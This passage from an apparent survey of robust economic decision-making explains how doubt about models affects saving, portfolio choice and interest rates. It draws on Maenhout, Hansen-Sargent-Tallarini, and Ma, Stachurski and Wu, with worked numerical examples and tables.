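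In *Robust optimal investment and consumption strategies with portfolio constraints and stochastic environment*, Garces and Shen (2024) prove a more general version of the result. Their investor can hold many risky assets, and interest rates, average returns and volatilities can change over time in a known way. As long as the investor can't sell short, doubt lowers spending when γ is above 1 and raises it when γ is below 1.

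### Separating timing from risk

There is no good reason for one number to describe both a person's attitude to risk and their attitude to waiting. Recursive utility gives the attitude to waiting its own parameter, ψ, which measures the willingness to shift spending over time. If ψ is 0.2, spending growth rises by 0.2 percentage points when the guaranteed return rises by one percentage point. Merton's investor has ψ = 1/γ by assumption, so γ determines both attitudes.

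Maenhout also solved the portfolio problem of a robust investor with such preferences, known as Duffie-Epstein-Zin preferences after the economists who developed them. The derivation above carries over with ψ in place of 1/γ:

spending/wealth = ψδ + (1 − ψ)(r + S²/(2(γ + θ)))

Doubt now lowers spending if ψ is below 1 and raises it if ψ is above 1, whatever the investor's dislike of risk. With γ = 5 and ψ = 1.5, spending rises from 4.3% of wealth to 4.6% as θ goes from 0 to 5. This investor is as cautious about shares as before and makes the same move into the safe asset, but saves less.

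Economists disagree about whether a realistic ψ is above or below 1. Many models of asset prices need ψ above 1 to fit the data, but economists also often set ψ = 1/γ with γ between 2 and 10, which puts it well below 1. The prediction that doubt raises saving therefore depends on the value of ψ, which the theory of doubt does not determine.

Pu and Zhang (2021), in *Robust Consumption Portfolio Optimization with Stochastic Differential Utility*, separate the two attitudes in a market where volatility changes at random. In their numerical examples, robust investors spend less and hold fewer shares than trusting ones, which they say agrees with common sense. The spending result is less reliable than the result for shares, because a different ψ is enough to reverse it in Maenhout's simpler market.

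The condition on ψ also appears in work unrelated to doubt. *Capital Risk* (Selden and Wei, 2018) compares a saver who can buy only a riskless asset with one who can also buy a risky asset. With standard preferences over two periods, access to the risky asset raises total saving only if ψ is above 1. Maenhout's investor with unlimited doubt holds no shares, which is equivalent to having no access to them. Losing the risky asset therefore raises saving only if ψ is below 1, as the spending rule predicts. Selden and Wei's result holds for any distribution of returns on the risky asset, so it does not depend on Merton's assumption of constant volatility.

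Selden and Wei are reluctant to call this saving precautionary. The usual precautionary saver builds a buffer against a risk they cannot avoid, such as losing a job. An investor in shares chooses how much risk to take and can remove it by selling. Maenhout's doubtful investor has already responded to the risk by selling shares, and saves more only because the remaining portfolio looks less rewarding.

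### Saving more and growing less

Doubt lowers both how much the investor spends and the returns the investor earns, so whether it leaves the investor richer depends on which effect is larger. The calculation that follows is worked out here from Maenhout's two rules rather than taken from a published paper.

If the reference model is right, shares earn a premium of 6%. The trusting investor with wealth of 100 and ψ = 0.2 then earns 4.8 in an average year and spends 3.5, so wealth grows by 1.3%. The doubter earns 3.4 and spends 3.0, so wealth grows by 0.4%. Doubt lowers the average return by 1.4 points but lowers spending by less than 0.6 points of wealth.

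In general, average growth is the riskless rate plus the premium earned on the risky share, minus the fraction spent:

growth = r + S²/(γ + θ) − spending/wealth

Substituting the spending rule with ψ = 1/γ gives

growth = (r − δ)/γ + (S²/(γ + θ)) × (γ + 1)/(2γ)

The second term always falls as θ rises, so doubt slows the growth of average wealth for every γ. When ψ is a separate parameter, the formula becomes

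growth = ψ(r − δ) + ((1 + ψ)/2) × S²/(γ + θ)

and doubt slows growth for every ψ too. The reason is that half of the premium an investor earns on shares is compensation for risk and doubt. When the investor sells shares, the average return falls by twice as much as R does. Spending responds only to the fall in R, and even someone who refuses to shift any spending over time cuts it by no more than that fall. Extra saving can therefore replace at most half of the lost return.

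The table keeps γ at 5 and compares full trust with θ = 5.

| ψ | Spending, full trust | Spending, θ = 5 | Growth, full trust | Growth, θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.8% | −0.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% | 4.6% | 0.5% | −1.2% |

Because the doubter's wealth grows more slowly, the amount of money the doubter holds in the safe asset eventually falls below the trusting investor's. With ψ = 0.2, the doubter begins with 77 in the safe asset and the trusting investor with 53. After 30 years the averages are about 87 and 78, and after about 43 years the trusting investor has more in the safe asset, despite keeping a smaller share of wealth there. With ψ = 1.5, this takes only about 21 years.

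These are averages, and a few very lucky outcomes pull up the average for an investor with many shares. Median wealth grows by 1.0% for the trusting investor and 0.4% for the doubter, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking can reverse, under Merton's link between ψ and γ, only if γ is below 1. An investor with γ below 1 borrows so heavily to buy shares that a little doubt increases the growth of median wealth.

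In return, the yearly volatility of the doubter's wealth and spending falls from 7.5% to about 3.8%. The doubter also loses less if shares turn out to be much worse than the reference model predicts. With no premium, the doubter's wealth shrinks by 1.0% a year and the trusting investor's by 1.5%. The doubter does better than the trusting investor only if the true premium is below 2.4%. The doubter's own worst case has a premium of 3%, so even if it came true, their wealth would shrink slightly faster than the trusting investor's.

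### A check against the published model

Balter and colleagues publish a spending rule for investors who doubt only the average return, and its last term differs from the one above. They limit how far the opponent can go instead of charging a penalty, and the guaranteed return becomes

R = r + γS²/(2(γ + θ)²)

With a limit instead of a penalty, the investor holds the same portfolio but counts on less from it. Maenhout's version adds the opponent's penalty back to the investor's value, as it did when it raised the value of the 100-or-nothing gamble from 27 to 38, but a limit has no penalty to add back. In the example R falls to 2.4%, so the doubter spends 2.7% of wealth instead of 3.0%. Average wealth then grows at 0.7% a year instead of 0.4%, still well below the trusting investor's 1.3%. Repeating the calculation with the limit shows that doubt also slows average growth for every γ in this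 case, so the result does not depend on the disputed penalty.

The difference also means that investors with identical portfolios can spend different amounts. Suppose three investors each hold 23% in shares. A pessimist who simply believes that the premium is 3% spends 2.7% of wealth. An investor with γ = 10, no doubts and Merton's link between ψ and γ spends 2.8%, and Maenhout's doubter spends 3.0%. In principle, spending could help distinguish doubt from pessimism or dislike of risk, but nobody measures household spending and impatience well enough to use a gap this small.

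Balter and colleagues also give figures for an investor with γ = 3 and an impatience of 2%, using postwar US estimates: an equity premium of 7.39%, a riskless rate of 0.72% and volatility of about 16%. If the investor has no doubt, their formulas give spending of 3.5% of wealth a year and average wealth growth of 4.3%. With the most doubt their model allows, the investor holds no shares and cuts spending to 1.1%. Wealth then shrinks by 0.4% a year, because spending still exceeds the riskless return.

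For doubts between these extremes, they find that misspecification reduces both shareholding and spending by more than ambiguity about the average return does. Under misspecification, the investor fears runs of bad years and spends a smaller fraction of wealth after losses, which raises the saving rate.

Pathak cites a related 2002 result by Kogan, Ross, Wang and Westerfield, who showed that if traders are wrong about the average return on shares and choose their own spending, their share of total consumption eventually shrinks toward zero. He asks why economists should study robust investors if the market will make them irrelevant. His question assumes that the reference model is true, which these investors doubt. If it is true, the doubter's average wealth after a century in the running example would be about 43% of that of a trusting investor who started with the same amount.

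### When everyone doubts at once

The analysis so far assumes that one investor becomes doubtful while prices stay the same. If all investors are alike and become doubtful at the same time, they all want to sell shares and lend the proceeds, and nobody wants to buy the shares or borrow the money.

In the simplest economies of this kind, safe claims are in zero net supply because each one is a loan from one investor to another, so assets and debts cancel. Output can't be stored, and people consume all of it each year. The population as a whole therefore can't hold more safe claims or save more. Instead, prices have to change until investors are content to hold the assets that exist.

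The growth formula shows how far the riskless rate must move. Let output grow at an average rate m with volatility s. Investors own the claim to all of it and hold no safe claims on balance, so their risky share is 100%. Maenhout's portfolio rule then requires a premium of (γ + θ)s² on that claim. Total wealth must grow at m, and putting these values into the growth formula gives

riskless rate = δ + m/ψ − ½(1 + 1/ψ)(γ + θ)s²

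More doubt lowers the riskless rate for every ψ, including values above 1, where an individual investor would respond to doubt by spending more. Doubtful investors want to hold the safe asset whether they spend more or less, and the rate must fall to discourage them. Selden and Wei find a similar mismatch when they add a risky asset to an economy without one. With standard preferences, the riskless rate falls even where individuals save less, though economists often read the lower rate as a sign of precautionary saving. A low riskless rate is therefore weak evidence that doubt has made people save more.

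A simple example can produce an equity premium in the 4% to 6% range that Maenhout reports. In this example, output grows by 2% a year with a volatility of 2%, while γ stays at 5 and δ at 4%. Shares are a small claim on the economy, with a volatility of 16% and returns perfectly correlated with output. Their premium is then (γ + θ) × 0.02 × 0.16, which is 1.6% if the investor has no doubt about the model (θ = 0) and 4.8% if θ = 10. If ψ = 1, raising θ from 0 to 10 lowers the riskless rate from 5.8% to 5.4%.

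This much doubt passes the statistical test in the illustration, because a statistician with a century of data would confuse the worst case with the reference model 16% of the time. But the illustration favors this explanation by assuming that shares move exactly in step with output. If the correlation were 0.5, a premium of 4.8% would require θ = 25, and the error rate would be below 1%. Doubt that passes the test can therefore explain much of the equity premium only if shares are closely tied to what people consume.

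Models fitted to actual consumption have needed even higher risk aversion. According to *Doubts or Variability?*, a set of QuantEcon lecture notes on this debate, Thomas Tallarini had to set risk aversion at about 50 or 75, depending on how he modeled consumption growth, to account for both the equity premium and the low riskless rate. Robert Lucas thought such values implausible. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent replied in 2009 that most of this apparent risk aversion could be doubt about the model. Their interpretation makes the high values more plausible, though the model still needs them.

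A constant level of doubt does not explain why share prices swing more than company profits seem to justify, either. Balter and colleagues find that fear of misspecification can produce these swings even when the economy is steady, because the investor's pessimism changes with past returns. In *Generalized Robustness and Dynamic Pessimism*, Maenhout, Vedolin and Xing (2020) estimate changing pessimism from survey data and find that it follows the business cycle. Their measure helps match the high equity premium and the volatility of prices.

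If some investors are more doubtful than others, the doubtful ones can build up safe holdings after all by lending to the less doubtful, who use the money to buy the doubtful investors' shares. The reserves of the doubtful are then the debt of the less doubtful. The exchange is voluntary, and it gives the less doubtful investors control of more of the economy's productive assets. All investors can hold more reserves at once only if the economy can produce or store something safe, such as grain.

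## A consumer who distrusts forecasts of future income

In *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini (1999) study an economy in which everyone can add to their reserves at the same time, because whatever people don't consume today earns a fixed, riskless return. People doubt their forecasts of future income. They own no shares, so this doubt can change how much they save but cannot lead them to shift wealth from risky assets to safe ones.

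### One safe return and an uncertain income

In the simplest version of the model, a consumer who spends c gets utility −(c − b)². The constant b is the bliss point, the level of spending beyond which more would add nothing, and the consumer normally spends less than that. The discount factor β is the weight on next period's utility relative to this period's, so a lower β means more impatience. Savings grow by a factor R each period. The model assumes βR = 1, so the return on saving exactly offsets impatience, and a consumer who trusts the income forecasts plans to keep spending constant.

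Income has a lasting part and a passing part. In the example in QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings*, β is 0.95 and R is about 1.053. Surprises have a standard deviation of 0.15 for lasting income and 0.30 for passing income. The trusting consumer spends all of the lasting part, 5% of the passing part and 5% of any savings. A permanent raise of 1 therefore raises spending by 1, while a one-off bonus of 1 raises it by 0.05, now and in every later period.

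Spending then changes only when there is news about income, and the variance of those changes is

α² = 0.15² + (0.05 × 0.30)² = 0.0227

Lasting surprises account for 99% of this figure, although the passing ones are twice as large.

The imagined opponent can shift the average of the income shocks by v standard deviations but incurs a penalty of v²/k. The number k measures the consumer's doubt, and k = 0 means full trust. Since a shift of v has a relative entropy of ½v², k equals 2/λ, where λ is the entropy penalty. The opponent may choose a new v each period. Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002) point out in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering* that v can depend in any way on past events, so the consumer is guarding against wrong dynamics as well as a wrong average. Maenhout's investor, by contrast, assumed that the average was constant.

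### Saving out of doubt

Economists usually explain precautionary saving by the shape of marginal utility, the value of one more unit of spending. Suppose a person will spend either 50 or 150 next year, with equal probability, and has logarithmic utility, so that marginal utility is 1/c, where c is spending. The average of 1/50 and 1/150 is 0.0133, compared with 0.01 if spending were certain to be 100. The risk makes an extra unit of savings worth a third more, so the person saves more. It has this effect because 1/c is convex, which means that spending 50 less raises marginal utility by more than spending 50 more lowers it.

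With quadratic utility, marginal utility is linear in spending c and equals 2(b − c). If b is 200, marginal utility is 300 when spending is 50 and 100 when spending is 150. If the two levels are equally likely, the average is 200, the same as with a certain 100, so the risk gives no reason to save. But if the consumer distrusts these odds and plans for a worst case in which the bad outcome has a 60% probability, expected marginal utility rises to 220, and the consumer values savings 10% more. Doubt has this effect even with quadratic utility because it lowers the average spending the consumer plans for, whereas ordinary precautionary saving responds to the spread of outcomes.

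QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* splits the consumer's problem into two steps. The consumer works out the best plan as if future income were known, then replaces the unknown income with forecasts. The consumer's doubt changes only the forecasts used in the second step.

The two motives also differ in how spending responds to news. *Induced uncertainty, market price of risk, and the dynamics of consumption and wealth* (Luo and Young, 2016) compares doubt with constant absolute risk aversion, a form of utility in which the dislike of a given money gamble doesn't depend on wealth. A consumer with this utility has convex marginal utility and saves as a precaution, but responds to a change in permanent income (the spending that lifetime resources can sustain) just as the trusting quadratic consumer does. A doubtful consumer responds more, cutting spending further and saving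 more after bad news about lifetime resources.

### Why bad shocks last longer in the worst case

Savings protect the consumer well against a temporary fall in income but much less against a lasting one, because no ordinary stock of savings can replace the lost income forever. An opponent who is penalized for every distortion therefore distorts temporary shocks only slightly and concentrates on slow, lasting changes.

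Because the consumer's loss is quadratic, the worst-case effect of an income shock grows over time. Let g = b − c be the shortfall of spending from the bliss point. The loss is g², so a further fall in income hurts more when the shortfall is already large, and the opponent's best shift is proportional to g. A bad shock widens the shortfall, so the opponent chooses a larger downward shift in the next period, which widens the shortfall further. Under the reference model, a shock causes a single, permanent change in the expected shortfall. In the worst case, the expected shortfall is multiplied each period by a factor ζ, slightly above 1.

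Estimates for the United States suggest that a small error about the persistence of income shocks can greatly change how much a consumer should spend. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* reports that, once short-run movements have died out, the persistent part of income keeps 99.8% of its level from one quarter to the next. With the other estimates fixed and no habits, the trusting consumer's rule implies that spending should rise by about 2.0 times the initial size of a persistent shock, because the shock builds up over several quarters before it fades. (QuantEcon's figure is 0.41 times, but its sum stops after 50 quarters.) The response would be 3.4 times if the shock never faded, and about 0.8 times if persistence were 99%. A shock that fades by 0.2% a quarter takes almost 90 years to lose half its size, so it is hard to distinguish from a permanent one with a few decades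 of data.

### When doubt and impatience cancel

A doubtful consumer wants to save more and an impatient one wants to save less. Hansen and colleagues proved that in this model the two can offset each other exactly. A trusting consumer with discount factor β makes the same plan as a consumer with doubt k and the lower discount factor

β − kα²β/(1 − β)

provided that k is not too large. With β = 0.95, α² = 0.0227 and k = 0.1, the reduction is 0.1 × 0.0227 × 0.95/0.05, or 0.043, and the matching discount factor is about 0.907.

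The plans agree because the same spending leaves both consumers with no wish to move spending between periods. This requires marginal utility today to equal R times the discount factor times expected marginal utility next period. For the trusting consumer, R times the discount factor is 1 and the expected shortfall is constant, so the condition holds. For the doubtful consumer, R times the discount factor is only 0.907/0.95, or about 0.955, but the worst-case shortfall next period is larger than today's by a factor ζ of 1.048. The product is again 1, so the condition holds for this consumer too.

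The opponent's own calculation produces that 1.048. Along these matching pairs, a shortfall of g has a lifetime cost of g²/(1 − β), apart from a constant, whatever the level of doubt. The opponent therefore minimises

v²/k − (g + αv)²/(1 − β)

and setting the derivative to zero gives

g + αv = g/(1 − kα²/(1 − β))

The factor multiplying g on the right is ζ, and it equals the ratio of the trusting consumer's discount factor to the doubtful one's.

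| Doubt k | Matching discount factor | Feared growth of the shortfall per period | Periods for it to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0% | never |
| 0.02 | 0.941 | 0.9% | 76 |
| 0.05 | 0.928 | 2.3% | 30 |
| 0.10 | 0.907 | 4.8% | 15 |

All four consumers spend the same amount in every period if they receive the same income. QuantEcon's *A Robust LQ Bewley Model* checks this by solving the problem separately for several levels of doubt, and the spending rules agree to at least eleven decimal places. Moving a discount factor by 1% from its matching value changes at least one coefficient of the rule by 0.26 or more, so the rules would not agree for just any choice of discount factors.

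The same lecture simulates 20,000 people with twelve levels of doubt and matching discount factors, each receiving their own income shocks. After 40 periods, the correlation between doubt and spending is essentially zero. In most models where people differ in patience and face the same interest rate, the most patient eventually own all the wealth. Here the impatient people are also the doubtful ones, and their fear of the future stops them from running down their savings.

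### The breakdown point

As k rises, so does the rate at which the consumer fears the shortfall will grow. At

k = (1 − β)²/α²

which is about 0.110 in the example, the feared growth rate reaches the interest rate of 5.3%. The matching discount factor has then fallen to β², or 0.9025. The squared shortfall grows by a factor of 1.108 each period, exactly cancelling a discount factor of 0.9025, so each future period adds as much to the discounted loss as the one before. The total is infinite, and QuantEcon concludes that the robust problem has no solution for stronger doubt. The worked value of k = 0.1 is already 91% of the way to this limit.

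More volatile income lowers the limit. If α² doubles, the largest admissible k falls to 0.055, because the opponent can now do twice the damage for the same penalty on distortions. This limit is mathematical and doesn't mean that very doubtful people with unsteady incomes stop making plans. With enough data, a stricter limit can apply. A sample of 40 observations can barely rule out a worst case at the breakdown point, but 160 observations would rule out much weaker doubts.

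The value of k also has no meaning on its own because it depends on the units of spending. Measuring the same economy in cents instead of dollars would change k without changing anyone's doubts, so only the product kα² is comparable.

### Doubt as extra patience

If a consumer starts to distrust forecasts of their income while their discount factor stays at 0.95, nothing offsets the distrust, so they save more. According to Hansen and colleagues' other equivalence theorem, this consumer behaves like one who trusts the forecasts but has a higher discount factor.

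QuantEcon states the result using the variance of the doubtful consumer's own spending changes. In terms of the trusting consumer's α², it reduces to a simple rule. The expected shortfall shrinks each period by a fraction

s = kα²(1 − β)/((1 − β)² − βkα²)

and the equivalent discount factor is β/(1 − s). For a mild doubt of k = 0.02, s is 1.1% and the equivalent discount factor is 0.961.

The doubtful consumer's spending starts lower and then rises. If lifetime resources could sustain a constant shortfall of 2, the trusting consumer accepts it, while the doubtful one starts with a shortfall of 2.42, saving an extra 0.42 in the first period. If the reference model is right, the doubtful consumer's shortfall should shrink by 1.1% a period, and after about 17 periods the accumulated savings should let that consumer spend more than the trusting one. The doubtful consumer's spending also responds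 21% more strongly to news, in line with Luo and Young's result.

This consumer has no risky asset to give up, so every unit saved out of doubt earns R and adds to wealth. Maenhout's investor, by contrast, never saved enough extra to make up for the returns lost by selling shares. Because the return here comes from production, the whole population can save more at once without anyone going into debt.

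This accumulation has a ceiling, however. The opponent's shift is proportional to the gap between spending and the bliss point, b, so both shrink to zero as spending approaches b. A consumer who could afford to spend b forever would have nothing to fear and no reason to save more. The ceiling comes from quadratic utility, not from the theory of doubt, and few economists believe that real people have a bliss point. If utility always rose with spending, doubt could continue to influence saving at any level of wealth.

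The result for the whole population depends on the return being fixed. Nie, Luo and Young (2015) study doubt in a model economy where people insure themselves by lending to one another, and find that it lowers the equilibrium interest rate. They estimate that a typical consumer would pay about 15% of initial wealth to be rid of model uncertainty.

### What the US data could and could not settle

Hansen and colleagues fitted their model to quarterly US data from the start of 1970 to the third quarter of 1996. They counted nondurable goods and services as consumption, and durable goods and gross private investment as investment, after removing steady growth of 0.33% a quarter. They could not estimate k from these data because of the equivalence theorem, so they estimated the model as if consumers had no doubts, then used the theorem to list the combinations of doubt and impatience that fit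 equally well.

The estimated discount factor was 0.9971 a quarter, which implies a real interest rate of about 2.5% a year after allowing for growth. The full model adds habits, so that satisfaction depends on spending relative to past spending, and the data strongly support this version. Luo and Young explain why a model in which consumers distrust their income forecasts needs some such addition. US consumption responds less to permanent changes in income than a model with trusting consumers predicts, and adding distrust makes the predicted response even larger.

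Using a simpler version with parameters from these estimates, QuantEcon calculates the effect of doubt with the discount factor held at 0.9971. The doubtful consumer behaves like a trusting one with a discount factor of 0.99953, so impatience appears to fall from 1.2% to 0.2% a year. The response of spending to news rises by 84%, and the expected shortfall shrinks by about 0.24% a quarter, so the doubtful consumer's expected spending would take roughly 60 years to overtake the trusting one's.

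An economist who sees only what people earn, spend and save could therefore describe the same household as patient and trusting of its income forecasts, or as less patient and distrustful of them. This ambiguity is exact only under quadratic utility, but it is a reason not to treat large savings as evidence of distrust. Small savings are not evidence of trust either, since a distrustful household may also be impatient.

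Hansen and colleagues used asset prices to distinguish the explanations. Consumers who make the same plans can value risky assets differently, because those who distrust their forecasts value the assets using the worst-case model. QuantEcon shows that if the worst case shifts the average shock by 0.1 standard deviations, the market price of risk (the highest Sharpe ratio any asset can offer) rises by about 0.1.

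Market prices reflect the doubts of investors as a group, so they reveal little about an individual household. A change in the household's circumstances would reveal more. The trusting consumer with a discount factor of 0.95 and the doubtful one with k = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.928 save the same amount at first. If their incomes become more volatile around the same forecasts, the trusting consumer's plan stays the same, because with quadratic utility the spread of outcomes doesn't affect it. The doubtful consumer starts to save more, because larger shocks let the opponent do more harm.

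## Households that cannot borrow: when more doubt means more saving, and when it does not

The consumer who distrusted income forecasts could borrow freely against future earnings and had quadratic utility, which made doubt interchangeable with patience. Ma, Stachurski and Wu (2026) drop both assumptions in *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets*. Their households cannot borrow, cannot insure their uncertain income, and can save only in one safe asset. Doubt usually makes these households save more, but if income is persistent, a household with strong doubts can save less than one with moderate doubts. As long as households are impatient, their savings eventually stop growing, however strong the doubt.

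### Doubt and saving over two periods

A household lives for two periods. It chooses how much of its initial wealth to save, then spends its savings plus an unpredictable income in the second period. It values the second period by Hansen and Sargent's formula, in which 1/λ measures its doubt and a value of zero means full trust. With logarithmic utility, exponential tilting multiplies the weight of each outcome by c^(−1/λ), where c is spending in that outcome.

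In an example from Ma and colleagues, the discount factor β is 0.5, savings earn no interest, and second-period income is 1 or 2 with equal probability. If a household with doubt 1/λ = 1 and wealth of 5.62 saves 1, it will spend either 2 or 3 next period. The worst case gives these outcomes weights of 1/2 and 1/3, so the low income has a probability of 60%. An extra unit of savings has a marginal utility of 1/2 if spending is 2 and 1/3 if spending is 3. The average is 0.417 at even odds and 4% higher, 0.433, at the worst-case odds. Saving 1 is this household's best choice, while a trusting household with the same wealth would save 0.94.

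As in the quadratic model, doubt raises saving by giving more weight to low income, when an extra unit is worth most. Even a household with unlimited doubt would save only 1.21, because it would act as if it were certain to earn 1.

In a version of the model with firms, the return on saving falls when every household saves more, because savings finance firms' capital and each extra unit of capital adds less to output than the one before. Suppose capital earns a third of output, β is 0.95, and a worker's productivity is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Raising 1/λ from 0 to 1 then increases the capital stock by 8% and lowers the gross return by 5%.

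### Why patience no longer stands in for doubt

In the quadratic model, doubt scales the expected marginal value of savings by the same multiplier at every level of wealth, so a single change in the discount factor can reproduce its effect. But in the two-period example, this multiplier depends on wealth.

At a wealth of 5.62, doubt raises the marginal value of savings by 4%. A trusting household would need a discount factor of 0.52 instead of 0.5 to save the same amount. At a wealth of 8.72, the doubtful household saves 2 and will spend either 3 or 4. The proportional gap between these outcomes is smaller, so the worst-case probability of low income is 57% and doubt raises the marginal value of savings by 2%. A trusting household would need a discount factor of 0.51 to save as much.

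No single discount factor fits both cases. A trusting household with a factor of 0.52 would match the doubtful one at the lower wealth but save 2.04 at the higher wealth, where the doubtful household saves 2. In principle, an economist who observed the same household's saving at different levels of wealth could tell doubt from patience. But a 2% difference would be very hard to detect in real data, and the economist would also have to know the shape of the household's utility function.

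### What persistence changes

In the full model of Ma and colleagues, households live forever. Doubt then affects both how a household values each possible future and how likely it considers that future. The results depend on whether this year's income helps predict next year's.

If income is independent from one year to the next, then at given prices a more doubtful household saves more at every level of wealth at which a less doubtful one would save anything. More doubt also shifts the whole long-run distribution of wealth up, so for any amount of money, the fraction of households that own at least that much rises or stays the same. The model can have several equilibrium interest rates, and both the lowest and the highest fall.

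Real incomes are persistent, and for these the paper assumes that a higher income today makes higher incomes more likely tomorrow. Under this assumption, a household with any doubt saves at least as much as a trusting one, and strictly more wherever the trusting one saves. Sufficiently strong doubt also produces more saving than any weaker doubt. At intermediate levels, however, an increase in doubt can reduce a household's saving, and can even reduce total saving and raise equilibrium interest rates. Without the persistence assumption, doubt can lower saving even below its level under full trust.

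This corrects a theorem in Bommier and Le Grand (2019), *Risk Aversion and Precautionary Savings in Dynamic Settings*, that risk aversion "unambiguously increases savings" for any income process of this persistent kind. The theorem seemed to cover doubt too, because the same formula describes risk aversion and doubt. Ma and colleagues found a counterexample that meets all its assumptions. The theorem still holds for independent income, and for comparisons with no doubt or with very strong doubt.

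### A household that stops saving as its doubt grows

The reversal is easiest to explain with a three-period example. Utility is the square root of spending, β is 0.75, and savings earn no interest. The household starts with 2.08 in cash. In the middle period it earns either 1 or 1.56, with equal probability. In the last period it has a one in four chance of earning 1, whatever it earned in the middle period. Otherwise it earns 9 if its middle-period income was 1, and 81 if it was 1.56.

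In the middle period the household spends everything it has, because its prospects are so good that saving is never worthwhile, so any saving happens in the first period. Saving one unit lowers first-period utility by 0.347. It raises middle-period utility by 0.5 if income is low and by 0.4 if income is high, and the household discounts either gain by multiplying it by 0.75. Saving is therefore worthwhile only if the household's worst-case probability of low income is above 62.5%.

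| Doubt 1/λ | How much better high income is than low | Worst-case chance of low income | Does the household save? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.63 | 50.0% | No |
| log 2, or 0.69 | 0.84 | 64.2% | Yes |
| log 3, or 1.10 | 0.45 | 62.0% | No |
| 2 | 0.27 | 63.2% | Yes |

The second column is the gap in lifetime utility between earning the high and the low income in the middle period. The worst-case odds of low income are exp(gap/λ) to 1, so they depend on both the doubt and the gap.

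Raising doubt from log 2 to log 3 has two opposing effects. First, the household puts more weight on the worse outcome. If the gap stayed at 0.84, the worst-case chance of low income would rise from 64% to 72%. Second, the gap shrinks. High income is attractive mainly because it may lead to 81 later, and a more doubtful household values that prospect less. The future then looks almost as bleak after a good year as after a bad one, so the imagined opponent gains less by making the bad year likely. The smaller gap brings the worst-case chance of low income down to 62%, and the household stops saving.

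If both middle incomes led to the same prospects, the gap would stay at 0.25 at every level of doubt, and only the direct effect would remain. The reversal therefore occurs only if income is persistent.

When the household lives longer, doubt has a further effect. It changes how much the household will spend in each future state, and therefore how much an extra unit of savings would be worth there. Ma and colleagues give an exact formula that adds this effect to the other two, and doubt reduces saving whenever the sum is negative.

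The counterexample is enough to refute a theorem, but the amounts are tiny. At log 2, the household saves about 0.005 of its 2.08. The paper also simulates a long-lived household whose saving falls on three separate occasions as doubt increases, by about 25%, 18% and 15%. But its wealth is less than 0.0001 above the level at which it starts to save, so it saves less than 0.0001. Its discount factor is 0.5, and some of the income changes that matter have a probability of about one in 100,000.

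The levels of doubt are also extreme. With log utility and an annual discount factor of 0.96, a household with 1/λ = 1 already behaves as if its relative risk aversion were 26, and the simulation raises 1/λ to as much as a million. Large reversals remain possible in a realistic economy, but these examples give little reason to expect them. The examples do show that we can't assume saving rises steadily with doubt, particularly for households for whom a good year makes much better ones more likely.

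### Why the buffer stops growing

Ma and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, even a very doubtful household does not accumulate wealth without end. The first is that βR is below 1, where R is the gross return, so the return on saving does not fully make up for impatience. The second is that the household's dislike of a fixed money gamble fades as its wealth grows, as it does with logarithmic utility and with constant relative risk aversion.

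Wealth then has a ceiling. A household that starts below the ceiling never crosses it, and one that starts above it falls below in finite time. For a given return and wage, the same ceiling applies at every level of doubt. If a household at any income level also has some chance of moving to any other, the distribution of wealth across households settles into a single long-run pattern, though households keep moving up and down within it as their incomes change.

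Doubt can't push wealth beyond the ceiling because it can only change the probabilities of incomes that the reference model already allows. At worst, the household plans as if it will earn the lowest of those incomes in every future year. Even then, an impatient household with large savings prefers to spend some of them.

Doubt can justify a very large but finite buffer. Suppose income averages 1 a year and stays between 0.5 and 1.5, the safe return is 3%, β is 0.95 and utility is logarithmic. A household with unlimited doubt plans for an income of 0.5 in every future year. If it actually earns 1 every year, its wealth stops growing at about 11 years' worth of average income, because it then spends all its income and interest. If it earns 1.5 every year, its wealth stops growing at about 32 years' worth. A household that was certain of earning 1 every year would keep no savings.

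The ceiling depends on impatience. As βR approaches 1, total wealth grows without limit at every level of doubt, including none. This can't happen in equilibrium in the paper's economy, because firms demand only a finite amount of capital and the return falls before βR reaches 1. By contrast, the consumer with quadratic utility faced βR = 1, with only the bliss point as a limit.

### Adding shares

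A household with one safe asset can respond to doubt only by changing how much it saves. Luo's *Robustly Strategic Consumption-Portfolio Rules with Informational Frictions* adds a risky asset, so the household can also change how it divides its wealth between the two assets. The household has uncertain labour income and exponential utility (constant absolute risk aversion). It also has limited attention, but this matters little unless attention is very scarce.

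The household buys shares for their extra return, but it holds fewer if they tend to fall when its income does, because they would then add to its losses. Doubt divides the amount bought for the return by 1 + θ, where θ is a doubt parameter scaled as in Maenhout, and leaves the adjustment for income risk unchanged. In one of Luo's examples, raising θ from 1.5 to 3 reduces the total shareholding by 46% and increases precautionary saving by 61%. The household therefore adds to its safe reserves both by selling shares and by spending less.

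A more patient household then saves more but keeps the same amount in shares, while a more doubtful one saves more and sells some of its shares. When Luo removes the risky asset, more doubt is again equivalent to more patience, as it was under quadratic utility. The equivalence can therefore hold outside the quadratic model, although it fails with the logarithmic utility of the two-period example.

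Doubt always slowed the average growth of wealth for Maenhout's investor, who had no labour income. With labour income, doubt can slow it at first and then, beyond some point, speed it up again. A formula in *Ambiguity, Low Risk-Free Rates, and Consumption Inequality* (Luo, Nie and Young, 2015) divides the household's average saving into parts. Doubt increases the part that guards against income risk and reduces the part that comes from the extra return on shares. With Luo's parameters and full attention, total saving falls by about a third as θ rises from 0 to 1.5, then increases by about 9% as θ rises to 3.

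Luo also uses the model to explain why less educated Americans own fewer shares. Their incomes seem to move against the stock market, which should make shares more attractive to them. The model gives a well-educated investor a shareholding of 27.7. A less educated investor with the same doubts but less attention would hold 37.4, and one with twice the doubt would hold 26.4. The direction of the effect is plausible, but Luo chose these levels of doubt as illustrations and did not measure them.

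Luo, Nie and Wang (2017), in *Ignorance, Uncertainty, and Strategic Consumption-Portfolio Decisions*, study a household that also doesn't know how fast its income will grow on average. Doubt about the model and uncertainty about this growth rate reinforce each other, and the household's total loss from the two is more sensitive to doubt about the model.

### Doubt or dislike of risk?

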